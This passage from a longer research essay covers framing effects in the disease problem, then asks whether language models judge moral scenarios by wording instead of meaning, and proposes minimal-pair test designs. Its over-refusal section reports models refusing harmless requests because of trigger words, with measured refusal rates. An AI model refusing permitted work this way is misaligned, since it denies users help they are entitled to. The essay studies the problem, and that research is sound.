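Zhou and colleagues found further signs that people were not calculating. In another experiment, they made the gamble's expected value about 20% higher or lower than the sure option's, and neither change significantly affected how often people gambled. The framing effect also persisted when they set the gamble's chance of success at 25%, 47% or 72%. These values don't include very small probabilities. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* cites earlier work in which the effect changed when probabilities were low, or when the text gave percentages instead of numbers of lives.

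### Emotional reactions

The frame may also affect people's choices because a guaranteed rescue feels good and a guaranteed death feels bad. On this account, the sure option attracts people in the gain frame and repels them in the loss frame, while the gamble causes a weaker reaction because it mixes good and bad news. Kühberger describes a 2013 experiment that fits this. When people evaluated each option separately, the frame changed their opinion of the sure option but hardly affected their opinion of the gamble.

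Kühberger concludes that brain imaging research cannot yet show which explanation is correct. In 2006, De Martino and colleagues reported more activity in the amygdala, a region often associated with fear, when people chose in line with the frame. But one later study found no direct role for the amygdala, and another found that choices in line with the frame went with activity typical of a resting brain, which does not look like emotion overpowering self-control.

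The emotional account predicts that the framing effect will weaken if the sure programme mentions both the people who live and the people who die, because the programme should then no longer feel purely good or purely bad.

### Stating both outcomes

Several other explanations make the same prediction. Tombu and Mandel's *explicated valence account* (2015) holds that people prefer an option whose description mentions only something good to one that mentions both good and bad, and prefer the mixed description to one that mentions only something bad. In the standard problem, "200 people will be saved" is purely good and "400 people will die" is purely bad, while the gamble is mixed in both frames. Once the sure programme mentions both outcomes, every description is mixed and the preference should vanish. Fuzzy-trace theory also predicts no effect in this case, because one comparison between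 "some" and "none" favours the sure programme and the other favours the gamble.

For years, experiments seemed to confirm this, but most had fewer than 100 participants in the relevant conditions. DeKay assigned 477 people to those conditions. In the gain frame, the description of the sure programme gave the number of people who would be saved and the number who would not be saved. In the loss frame, it gave the number who would not die and the number who would die. People chose the gamble 25.0% of the time in the gain frame and 34.9% in the loss frame. The framing effect had shrunk from 23.7 percentage points to 9.9 but was still statistically significant, as it had been in a smaller experiment by DeKay and Dou in 2024. The earlier studies may have been too small to detect it. Most of them also took place in other countries, and none of those in a recent review used online samples.

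These descriptions leave nothing for the reader to fill in, so they come closer than the original disease problem to stating the same facts in different words. Missing information therefore seems to cause more than half of the usual effect, and something else causes the remaining ten or so points.

DeKay attributes the remaining effect to how people treat negation. In the gain frame, the description of the sure programme includes "400 people will not be saved", which sounds milder than the gamble's "no people will be saved" and so makes the sure programme look slightly better. In the loss frame, "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die", which makes the gamble look slightly better. On a scale where "no people will be saved" counts as −1, the best-fitting value for "400 people will not be saved" was −0.23. Of the eight models compared, only the one with this adjustment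 accounted for the remaining effect. DeKay added it after planning the study, but it also fitted the two earlier samples well.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

Readers may not take the two original descriptions to state the same facts. Mandel argued in 2014 that people often take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On these readings, 200 or more people survive in the gain frame and 200 or fewer in the loss frame, so it is sensible, and not contradictory, to prefer the sure programme in the first and avoid it in the second.

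Adding the word "exactly" should remove the ambiguity. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, report that with the original wording, 58% of Mandel's participants chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The difference fell from 32 points to 16, but each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs a version with "exactly" in class every year. In two recent years, with 250 students in total, 63% chose the sure programme in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. Mandel published a reply, but this evidence suggests that "exactly" does not remove the effect.

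*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) summarises a later experiment by Mandel that gives the idea more support. The framing effect appeared among people who read the number as "at least" but not among those who read it as exact, and it reversed among the minority who read it as "at most". However, the experiment did not assign these readings at random. People who already liked the sure programme may have interpreted its number generously because of that preference.

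"At least" readings probably contribute to the effect but are not necessary for it. Some of the effect remained in DeKay's experiment even though the complete descriptions also removed the ambiguity.

### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

Even when a number is exact, a listener may learn something from the speaker's decision to mention survivors instead of deaths. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, call this *information leakage*. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information-equivalent only if the listener can also learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "Half full" and "half empty" are logically equivalent but not information-equivalent, because people tend to call a cup half full when it has more in it than they expected.

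The argument needs only basic probability. Suppose a speaker can use description A or description B, and is more likely to use A when some condition C holds:

P(speaker says A | C) > P(speaker says A | not C)

It follows that C is more probable when the speaker has said A than when the speaker has said B:

P(C | speaker says A) > P(C | speaker says B)

In a made-up example, a programme has a 50% chance of doing better than expected. Officials describe its results in terms of lives saved 80% of the time when it does better than expected and 40% of the time when it does not. Otherwise they describe the results in terms of deaths. Someone who hears about lives saved should raise the probability that the programme did better than expected to 67%, and someone who hears about deaths should lower it to 25%. These two people have good reason to judge the programme differently, although the officials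 gave them logically equivalent facts.

The account predicts that frames lose their influence when the speaker's choice of words carries no useful information. Leong (2018) tested this by having speakers and listeners compete instead of cooperate. Speakers no longer chose frames according to what they had expected, and listeners no longer drew different conclusions from different frames. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that people's ability to work out an implied message may also help explain the influence of another kind of frame, sentences comparing one group with another, which can imply that boys are naturally better at maths.

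Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence of leakage in descriptions of a single quality, such as "75% lean" and "25% fat" beef, but say its role in choices between risks is less clear. Leakage also doesn't obviously explain why deleting the zero outcome removes the effect in the disease problem. Leakage may matter more in moral descriptions, where someone who writes "kill" instead of "save" often disapproves of the act.

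### Thinking harder and seeing both frames

If the framing effect depends on quick reactions, careful thought should reduce it. Mandel and Kapler cite a 1994 experiment in which the effect disappeared when people had to justify their choice in writing, and a 2008 study of medical decisions in which listing advantages and disadvantages reduced it. But people who habitually think carefully do not seem to be less susceptible. Mandel and Kapler measured reflection, open-mindedness, confidence with numbers and enjoyment of hard thinking in their own experiments with 190 students and 316 online workers. None of these traits significantly predicted who would choose in line with the frame.

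Careful thinkers may still have an advantage when they see both frames. In a 2003 study by LeBoeuf and Shafir, people who enjoy hard thinking answered more consistently than others when they saw both frames, but were just as susceptible when they saw only one. This suggests that they noticed the repetition and corrected for it. Levin and colleagues showed people the two frames a week apart and found no such advantage. On average, McDonald and colleagues still found a clear framing effect in the articles in which people saw both frames.

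### Are people reacting to the words themselves?

Some of the human effect may come from associations between words. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* after finding a framing effect in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They reasoned that if patterns in language are enough to produce the effect in a model that has no feelings about losses, the same patterns might contribute to it in people.

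In support, Suri and colleagues cite a 2012 report by Keysar and colleagues that the framing effect seems to disappear when people read the problem in a foreign language. The usual explanation is that a foreign language gives people more emotional distance. Suri and colleagues suggest instead that associations between words have less influence in a foreign language. They also mention two alternatives. Words may merely trigger emotional and mental processes in people, which then cause the effect, or the model may have learned abstract concepts similar to human ones.

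The foreign-language finding has not held up well. *The affect of negativity* (2021) reports two experiments from Utrecht, with 475 and 503 people, that compared native and foreign-language readers of Spanish and English. The researchers expected framing effects to be smaller in the foreign language, but they were equally large in both. This counts against both word association and emotion as explanations of framing effects, if either is supposed to be weaker in a foreign language. A smaller effect would also have been hard to interpret, because foreign-language readers may miss some of what the wording implies. *A Blind Spot in Research on Foreign Language Effects* argues that this research has neglected how people interpret the wording of the tasks.

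The second Utrecht experiment did find that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in the footbridge dilemma when they read it in a foreign language. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 97 results from 9,672 people and found a small average effect in the same direction (g = 0.23, where g is a close relative of Cohen's d). The effect was larger for dilemmas involving direct personal harm (g = 0.32) than for impersonal ones (g = 0.11).

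The foreign-language effect is different from a weaker framing effect. It is a difference in how people respond to the same dilemma in two languages, whereas a framing effect is a difference in how they respond to two descriptions in one language. Reading in a foreign language could make people more willing to sacrifice someone under both the "save" and the "kill" wording without changing the difference between their responses to the two.

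More direct evidence that words matter comes from work by Wallin and colleagues, described in *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior*, in which people's choices depended on how pleasant they found the words describing each option. But a simple link between "die" and "bad" cannot explain the disease problem, because both programmes in the loss frame contain the word "die", so the link would count against both. To favour the gamble, people have to respond to a phrase such as "nobody will die", where "nobody" negates "die".

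DeKay's results show that people respond to negation. In some conditions, the description of the sure programme stated only that 400 people would not be saved, or only that 200 people would not die, while the description of the gamble gave both outcomes. The framing effect then reversed, with people choosing the gamble 35.2% of the time in the saving frame and 25.5% in the dying frame. When the gamble's description also mentioned only the good outcome in the saving frame and only the bad outcome in the dying frame, the figures were 62.0% and 20.7%. The key words were still "saved" and "die", but people responded to the meaning of the whole phrases. A model that had learned the human effect should do the same.

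### Boundary conditions for a humanlike model

The table shows how each change affects the framing effect in people. A model should match the human results both where the effect persists and where it disappears. The first five rows are the most useful benchmarks because their human results are reasonably clear.

| Change to the problem | What happens to the effect in people | How well established |
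|---|---|---|
| Remove the zero outcome from the gamble | It disappears or nearly disappears | Well established |
| Leave only the zero outcome in the gamble | It becomes much larger | Well established |
| State both the good and the bad outcome of the sure programme | It shrinks, from 24 points to 10 in DeKay's experiment | Shrinking is well established; whether it ever vanishes is disputed |
| Describe the sure programme only as "not saved" or "not die" | It reverses | Fairly well established |
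| Write "exactly 200" | It remains | Fairly well established, though Mandel disagrees |
| Show both frames to one person | It remains on average, but some people become more consistent | Remaining is well established; the amount of correction is unclear |
| Ask for reasons before the choice | It shrinks or disappears in some experiments | Mixed |
| Use a foreign language | It disappeared in early work and was unchanged in the Utrecht experiments | Disputed |
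| Make the speaker a competitor | Listeners stop drawing different conclusions from the frames | Tentative, and not tested on the disease problem |

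## How a language model can judge by words instead of meaning

Unlike people, a model with a lexical shortcut might treat "nobody will die" as bad news because it contains "die". Ordinary training can produce such shortcuts because single words are often good clues to the right answer. The best evidence for them comes from models refusing harmless requests. The evidence on moral verdicts is more limited, and the main experiment tested models that are now old.

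### How a shortcut forms

During training, a program scores each of the model's predictions with a *loss*. If the model gave the correct answer a probability of *p*, the loss is −ln(*p*), which is about 0.05 when *p* is 95% and about 3 when *p* is 5%. The program then adjusts the model in ways that lower the average loss, whether they help the model follow whole sentences or only spot a word.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 invented descriptions of acts, each with the label "wrong" or "not wrong":

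| Description | Wrong | Not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "kill" | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Does not contain "kill" | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| All | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The ten exceptions are sentences such as "She killed an hour at the station" and "He fired into the air and killed nobody".

A model that ignores the text does best by giving "wrong" a probability of 43% every time, for an average loss of 0.68. If it checks only for "kill", and gives "wrong" 95% when the word is present and 30% when it is absent, the loss falls to 0.53. Learning to tell the ten exceptions from the other 190 sentences containing "kill" without error lowers the loss further, to 0.49. Checking for the word therefore lowers the loss almost four times as much as distinguishing the exceptions does, and it is much easier to learn. Without the ten exceptions, the word would predict the label perfectly in those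 200 sentences, and learning to read the rest of each sentence would not lower the loss at all.

An ordinary test, which uses new sentences from the same source, would not expose the problem, because the shortcut gives the right answer for 95% of the sentences that contain "kill". The shortcut would be right only half the time on a test where half of the "kill" sentences describe harmless acts.

The same arithmetic applies in pretraining, but pretraining text contains many exceptions, which a large model can learn. The example shows why shortcuts form, but current models may no longer rely on many of them.

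### Earlier tests for shortcuts

Researchers documented such shortcuts before today's chatbots existed. Much of the work used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could often pick the right label from the second sentence alone. The people who wrote the examples tended to use words such as "nobody" when writing contradictions, so a classifier could use those words to guess the label. Accidental clues like these are called *annotation artifacts*.

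McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen followed in 2019 with HANS, a test in which a familiar clue leads to the wrong answer. "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor", although the second sentence contains every word of the first. Models trained on the standard examples usually answered that it did. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues introduced *contrast sets*, in which experts make small edits to existing test questions, usually changing the correct answer. Models scored markedly worse on the edited questions. Changed-facts pairs apply the same idea to moral judgment.

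The models in those studies learned one task from one set of labelled examples. Current models learn from far more varied text, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that confusing opposites such as "good" and "bad", once a classic error, has become less frequent as models have grown, but they argue that failures remain common on unfamiliar prompts. They cite, among other examples, a 2025 study in which models given puzzles about what a character knows ignored the added detail that a container was transparent.

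But safety training partly recreates the older conditions. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, so certain words and topics almost always occur with a refusal.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Early chatbots sometimes refused questions like "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts of this kind. Later research has looked at how these refusals arise and how much they depend on single words.

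#### How training attaches refusals to wording

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured the association before and after training. They took harmful requests from a safety-training set and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to remove the harm and keep everything else. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which rarely refuses, on the original harmful requests paired with refusals.

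The model refused 3.63% of the harmless rewrites before fine-tuning and all of them afterwards. That result is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. A more informative version of the experiment added ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training data. The model still refused 71.37% of the harmless rewrites, but only 45.38% of paraphrases that had less in common with the harmful originals.

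Even with ordinary requests mixed in, some of the refusals were indiscriminate. In another comparison, the model refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about burglary. When Xue and colleagues replaced the roughly 22,000 ordinary requests with just 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, refusals of the maths problems fell to 0.99%. Like the ten exceptions in the invented example, the 248 requests helped because they paired suspicious wording with helpful answers. However, the model still refused 59.21% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 16.83% before any fine-tuning.

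The form of the refusals in the training data may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusals that only give reasons with training on refusals that put a stock sentence before the reasons. The stock sentence led to more false refusals, even when the opening contained no safety-related language. A fixed opening may make it easier for a model to link a word in the request directly to a refusal.

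#### Changing one word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested the effect of single words in eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence on refusals changed the rate by at most 2 points, so neither random variation nor editing alone can explain the larger drops.

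This is strong evidence that single words affect refusals, because the rest of the request stayed the same. It doesn't quite prove a shortcut, because language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning. A synonym without harmful associations can also make a request sound more innocent to a careful human reader, who might reasonably infer something about the person asking. Many refusals remained after the change, so they must have depended on something else.

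Zhang and colleagues also appended words to 20 harmless prompts that one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost always answered. Each prompt got one of the ten words that their measurements had linked most strongly to refusal. Words at that end of their scale were mainly sexual terms, slurs and names of violent crimes. Refusals rose by 37 points more than they did with neutral words. The added word had nothing to do with the request, but in 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated it as part of what the user wanted. The model had apparently interpreted the whole prompt differently, rather than reacting to the word regardless of its meaning.

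Other studies have used attribution methods, which estimate how much each word in a prompt contributed to the reply. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), the best of three methods identified the words that annotators had marked as sensitive, such as "bomb", with an accuracy of 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) found that Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and to the word fragment "ians". Attribution gives weaker evidence of a shortcut than replacing a word does, because a model that judged by meaning would also use the word "bomb" to decide whether to answer a question about a bomb.

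#### How often current models do this

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured refusals in six commercial models in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 |
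| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 |

The problem that XSTest exposed in 2023 has almost disappeared on XSTest. Models may have become better at reading such prompts, but developers have also had three years to train on similar ones. The newer collections still produce many refusals, but they don't isolate the effect of words, because their prompts often combine alarming vocabulary with sensitive subjects and some people might consider a few of them borderline.

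Refusal rates also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused none of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects when developers accessed it directly, and 0.34% in Anthropic's consumer chat service. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.09% and 0.47%, far below the 15.7% that Jordan measured on FalseReject. Anthropic chose its prompts to cover sensitive subjects, not to test alarming words. Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary, because the refusal rate depends partly on which words the prompts contain.

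Some refusals also come from a separate classifier, which many providers use to screen requests and which can stop one before the model finishes a reply. On OR-Bench-Hard, one such classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier caused almost three quarters of what a user would see as refusals. Anthropic ran its own test without these safeguards, which may explain part of the difference between its figures and what users experience.

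Refusals are also only indirect evidence about moral judgment. A model can refuse to explain how to do something it would call permissible, or explain how to do something it would call wrong. The research on refusals shows that training can tie a response to particular wording, but we need separate evidence to know whether the same thing happens to moral verdicts.

### Moral scenarios with small edits

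In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at .95, and suggested that models might stand in for some human participants. Schröder and colleagues, who tested moral ratings directly, suspected that the models did well because the scenarios resembled text in their training data. If so, an edit that changed a scenario's meaning but kept most of its words should change people's ratings much more than a model's.

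They chose 30 of the scenarios and made a small edit to each, as in the beard example. They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the edited scenarios from −4 (unethical) to 4 (ethical).

Four models received the same instructions, some example scenarios with ratings, and then the scenarios to rate, with ten repeats. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

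These are seven of the edits, with the average ratings before and after:

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" → "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its "owner" → "key" | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
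| Leaving children in a hot car for two "hours" → "seconds" | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair "cross" → "into" a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |
| Copying a classmate's exam "answer sheet" → "notes" | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people responded to the edits much more than the models did:

| Who rated the scenarios | Correlation between original and edited ratings | Average size of the change |
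|---|---|---|
| People | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .83 | 1.25 |

The correlation shows how well the original ratings predict the edited ones, but a model that halved every rating would still have a correlation of 1, so the average change is needed to show how far the ratings moved. For GPT-4o-mini, both figures show that the edits made little difference. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's also fell, from between .97 and .99 on the original scenarios to between .46 and .64 on the edited ones. Centaur did about as well as the Llama model it came from, so extra training on human answers made little difference here.

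#### What else could explain the result

Many of the edited scenarios are strange. In one, someone closes a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and in another, a man stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". A model might treat such wording as a mistake and rate the scenario the writer probably meant. The instructions warned against this, but a model may not have given the warning enough weight.

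The strangeness may have affected people as well. Their average rating of the man who kept his wife away from aliens was −0.06, but individual ratings varied widely, so some of the movement towards zero may reflect confusion about the scenario rather than a new moral judgment. People also still gave a positive average rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection, perhaps because many missed the change.

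These objections do not explain every case. The scenario in which someone finds an expensive briefcase is not bizarre. People stopped rating the finder's act as good when he looked for the key instead of the owner, but GPT-4o-mini rated looking for the key slightly higher. The prisoner scenario is also easy to understand, though a reader could believe that some rightfully convicted prisoners deserve release, and people disagreed about it more than about most scenarios.

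It is less clear that trigger words caused the failures. In the beard scenario, the edit removed "shame", the most obviously negative word, and the rating hardly moved. GPT-4o-mini's rating moved only from −4 to −3.61 when "laid off" replaced "executed" in a sentence about soldiers and surrendering troops. A shortcut for "shame" or "executed" would have produced a larger change. The model may have relied on the words that stayed in place, or it may have matched the whole sentence to a similar one from its training and repeated the usual judgment, which is closer to recall than to a lexical shortcut. Either would make a model miss a change in the facts, but adding one particular word to an unfamiliar sentence should change the verdict only if the model is using a lexical shortcut.

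GPT-4o-mini also responded to some of the edits. Its rating of the traps rose by 2.37 points when the victims were rats instead of stray cats, and its rating changed more than people's did when the student copied notes instead of exam answers.

The results for Llama and Centaur are weaker. After correction for multiple tests, neither model's correlation between original and edited ratings differed significantly from the human one (*p* = .277 for Llama and .119 for Centaur), but with only 30 scenarios, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. A second analysis tested whether the same line could describe the relationship between original and edited ratings for both people and the model. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both Llama (*p* = .007) and Centaur (*p* = .003). These models responded to the edits differently from people, but only for the two GPT models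 can we conclude that ratings barely followed the meaning.

All four models are now old, and GPT-4o-mini was small even for its time. The example ratings in the prompt also probably encouraged the models to give a bare number without reasoning, whereas many current models reason at length before they answer. A search found no repeat of the experiment on current models, though it would be cheap to run. For now, the 2025 result is evidence that a model can agree closely with people on familiar scenarios while missing simple changes in meaning, but we can't infer from it how often current models do so.

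### Moral vocabulary in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between moral vocabulary and verdicts in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The revised version of their study covers 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They scored the words of each scenario with a dictionary that estimates how strongly a word relates to five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They then used regression on 264,897 decisions about translated scenarios to estimate how each score related to whether a model called the act permissible.

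Vocabulary predicted the verdicts, but the pattern varied by language. In English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to judge an act permissible when the text contained more words about care and fairness, and less likely when it contained more words about loyalty, authority and sanctity. In Spanish, fairness words were associated with fewer permissible verdicts (a coefficient of −0.58) and authority words with more (+0.93). In Hindi, loyalty words were strongly associated with more permissible verdicts (+1.15) and sanctity words with fewer (−1.58).

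These associations do not show that models use lexical shortcuts, because a scenario's vocabulary usually matches its content. Scenarios with many words about care often describe someone looking after another person. A model that understood these scenarios perfectly would approve of most of them, and so would a model that only counted the words. The regression would find a positive association in both cases. The dictionary scores also indicate a word's theme but not whether someone respects or violates it, so "protect" and "hurt" can both count towards care.

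The differences between languages look more suggestive. The scenarios were translations of the same originals, so if models judged only the meaning, we might expect vocabulary to predict their verdicts in roughly the same way in every language. But Farid and colleagues also had to translate the dictionary by machine. When they translated it back into English, its similarity to the original ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic, where 1 is a perfect match. A word may therefore receive a misleading score in one language and an accurate one in another.

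The models' comprehension also varied by language. On dilemmas written separately in each language, they matched the majority human choice much better in English than in Hindi (weighted F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.32). Poor comprehension could make a model rely more on familiar words, but it could also make its answers more random or cause it to misread the scenario in some other way. The regression cannot separate these possibilities. Researchers would need to compare versions of the same scenario with and without moral vocabulary to find out whether the words themselves change the verdict.

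## Designing minimal pairs that tell the explanations apart

To test whether a word such as "kill" changes a verdict by itself, researchers have to vary only that word. The original lever pair changes both the frame and the word. A few more versions of the prompt can separate their effects, and further checks can test the other explanations.

### Measuring the wording shift

For the lever pair, the formula is:

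wording shift = P(yes | "save" version) − P(yes | "kill" version)

Researchers estimate each probability by running that version many times and counting the yes answers. If the shares of yes answers are *p* and *q*, each from *n* runs, the standard error of the wording shift is:

√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) ÷ *n*)

In the earlier example, with 80 and 35 yes answers out of 100, the wording shift of 0.45 has a standard error of 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.57. With only 10 runs of each version, the same percentages would give an interval from 0.06 to 0.84.

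Many studies report a *flip rate* instead, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two versions. If researchers compare one run of each version, the verdicts differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same version also differ sometimes, and this noise floor averages *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) across the two versions. Subtracting one from the other gives:

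flip rate − average noise floor = (*p* − *q*)²

The flip rate therefore exceeds the noise floor by the square of the wording shift. In the example, the flip rate is 59% and the noise floor 39%, and the difference of 0.20 is 0.45 squared. A wording shift of 0.10 would raise the flip rate by only one percentage point, so a flip rate close to the noise floor does not rule out a real shift. The flip rate also doesn't show which wording produced more yes answers.

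### Separating the frame from the word

The background of the story needs a change first. If it already says that the trolley will "kill" five people, the trigger word occurs in every version. A better background says that the trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape, and that one person who cannot escape is standing on the side track. Researchers can then vary the frame and the word independently, in a 2×2 design:

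| | Without "kill" | With "kill" |
|---|---|---|
| Saving frame | Pulling the lever will save five people. | Pulling the lever at Beaver Kill station will save five people. |
| Loss frame | Pulling the lever will end one person's life. | Pulling the lever will kill one person. |

In the top right version, "Kill" is part of a place name and comes from an old Dutch word for a stream, so it has no bearing on the moral question. The bottom left version leaves out the word "kill" but still describes the same death and makes the lever the cause of it. A phrase such as "one person will not survive" would work less well because it leaves out the cause as well as the word.

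A regression then estimates how much each feature contributes:

P(yes) = b₀ + b₁F + b₂W + b₃FW

F is 1 in the loss frame and 0 in the saving frame, and W is 1 if "kill" appears and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b₁ is the effect of the frame without the word, b₂ is the effect of the word in the saving frame, and b₃ is the interaction, the extra effect of having both. These numbers for three models are invented:

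| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, saving frame without "kill" | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Yes, saving frame with "kill" | 78% | 40% | 76% |
| Yes, loss frame without "kill" | 38% | 77% | 74% |
| Yes, loss frame with "kill" | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Frame (b₁) | −0.42 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Word (b₂) | −0.02 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| Interaction (b₃) | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.35 |

The wording shift on the original pair, the first row minus the fourth, is 0.45 for all three models. For model A, the frame coefficient is 0.38 − 0.80 = −0.42, the word coefficient is 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02, and the interaction is the remaining −0.01 needed to reach 0.35. Model A responds to the loss frame whether or not the text contains "kill", as the human framing effect would predict. Model B responds to "kill" even when the word is only part of a station's name, as it would if it were using a lexical shortcut.

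Model C responds to "kill" only when the word describes what happens to the person. It might have a narrower shortcut for a phrase like "kill one person", or it might infer that a writer who chose "kill" disapproves of the act. People may make the same inference, so the 2×2 design needs human participants too. A fifth version, "Pulling the lever at Beaver Kill station will end one person's life", would test whether the place name also has no effect on model C in the loss frame.

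DeKay's experiment on people used the same idea on a larger scale. It crossed the saving and dying frames with nine ways of mentioning good and bad outcomes. In a regression, the frame and the outcomes mentioned each clearly affected people's choices, but the interaction between them was not significant. In an earlier experiment, *Gain-Loss Framing and Choice*, Mandel varied the wording ("saved" or "die") independently of whether the outcome itself was good or bad, and found that neither affected choices.

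#### Where to put an idle word

A place name is an imperfect test because a model may represent the capitalised "Kill" with a different token from the verb, so the name might not trigger a shortcut for the verb. A quotation avoids this problem, as in "Pulling the lever beside the old 'Speed can kill' poster will save five people", although the poster might make the scene seem more dangerous.

Researchers can also negate the word: "Pulling the lever will save five people and will not kill any of them." The facts stay the same, but the model now has to process "not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports that open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store", and suggests that they attended to the robbery and ignored "NOT". But the same models agreed with the positive statements only 29% of the time, so a general tendency to disagree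 could produce similar figures.

A factual question, such as "How many people will die if someone pulls the lever?", can show whether the model understood the negation. The two versions of the sentence should differ only in the negation. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) compares "They should" with "They should not" before the same action in 14 scenarios. It also uses longer versions that add a goal and a condition, but does not attribute their effects to negation alone.

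### Allowing for how firm the verdict is

A model can be sensitive to wording and still show almost no wording shift on a dilemma where its verdict is firm. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, describes this with a formula for the probability that a model favours an act:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's underlying stance, from −1 to 1, which Huang measured separately with rating scales. The prompt's form shifts that stance up or down by m, and s determines how gradually the verdict changes as the stance moves. With invented values of m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the two forms give 73% and 27% if the model has no preference (θ = 0), a difference of 46 points. If it strongly favours the act (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%, a difference of only 4 points, though the shift in stance is the same size.

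Huang used the formula for answer formats, but it also applies to frames. Researchers should therefore include dilemmas on which the model's probability of answering yes, P, is close to 50%, and estimate the effects with logistic regression, which models the log odds, ln(P ÷ (1 − P)), instead of P. Otherwise an interaction between frame and word may appear only because P was already close to 0% or 100% in one version.

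A reversal is also stronger evidence when the original verdict was firm. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models with more verdicts near 50% generally reversed more often, as the formula predicts. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were decisive on the original scenarios and still often reversed when a variation added emotional or consequentialist considerations. These may well be relevant to the verdict, so the reversals aren't necessarily framing effects.

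### Changing the facts

A model that answered no to every prompt would have a wording shift of zero in every comparison so far. It would pass any test that only checks whether the verdict stays the same, even though it ignores the prompt completely. Researchers therefore need changed-facts pairs as well, and a second measure:

fact shift = P(yes | facts that favour the act) − P(yes | facts that count against it)

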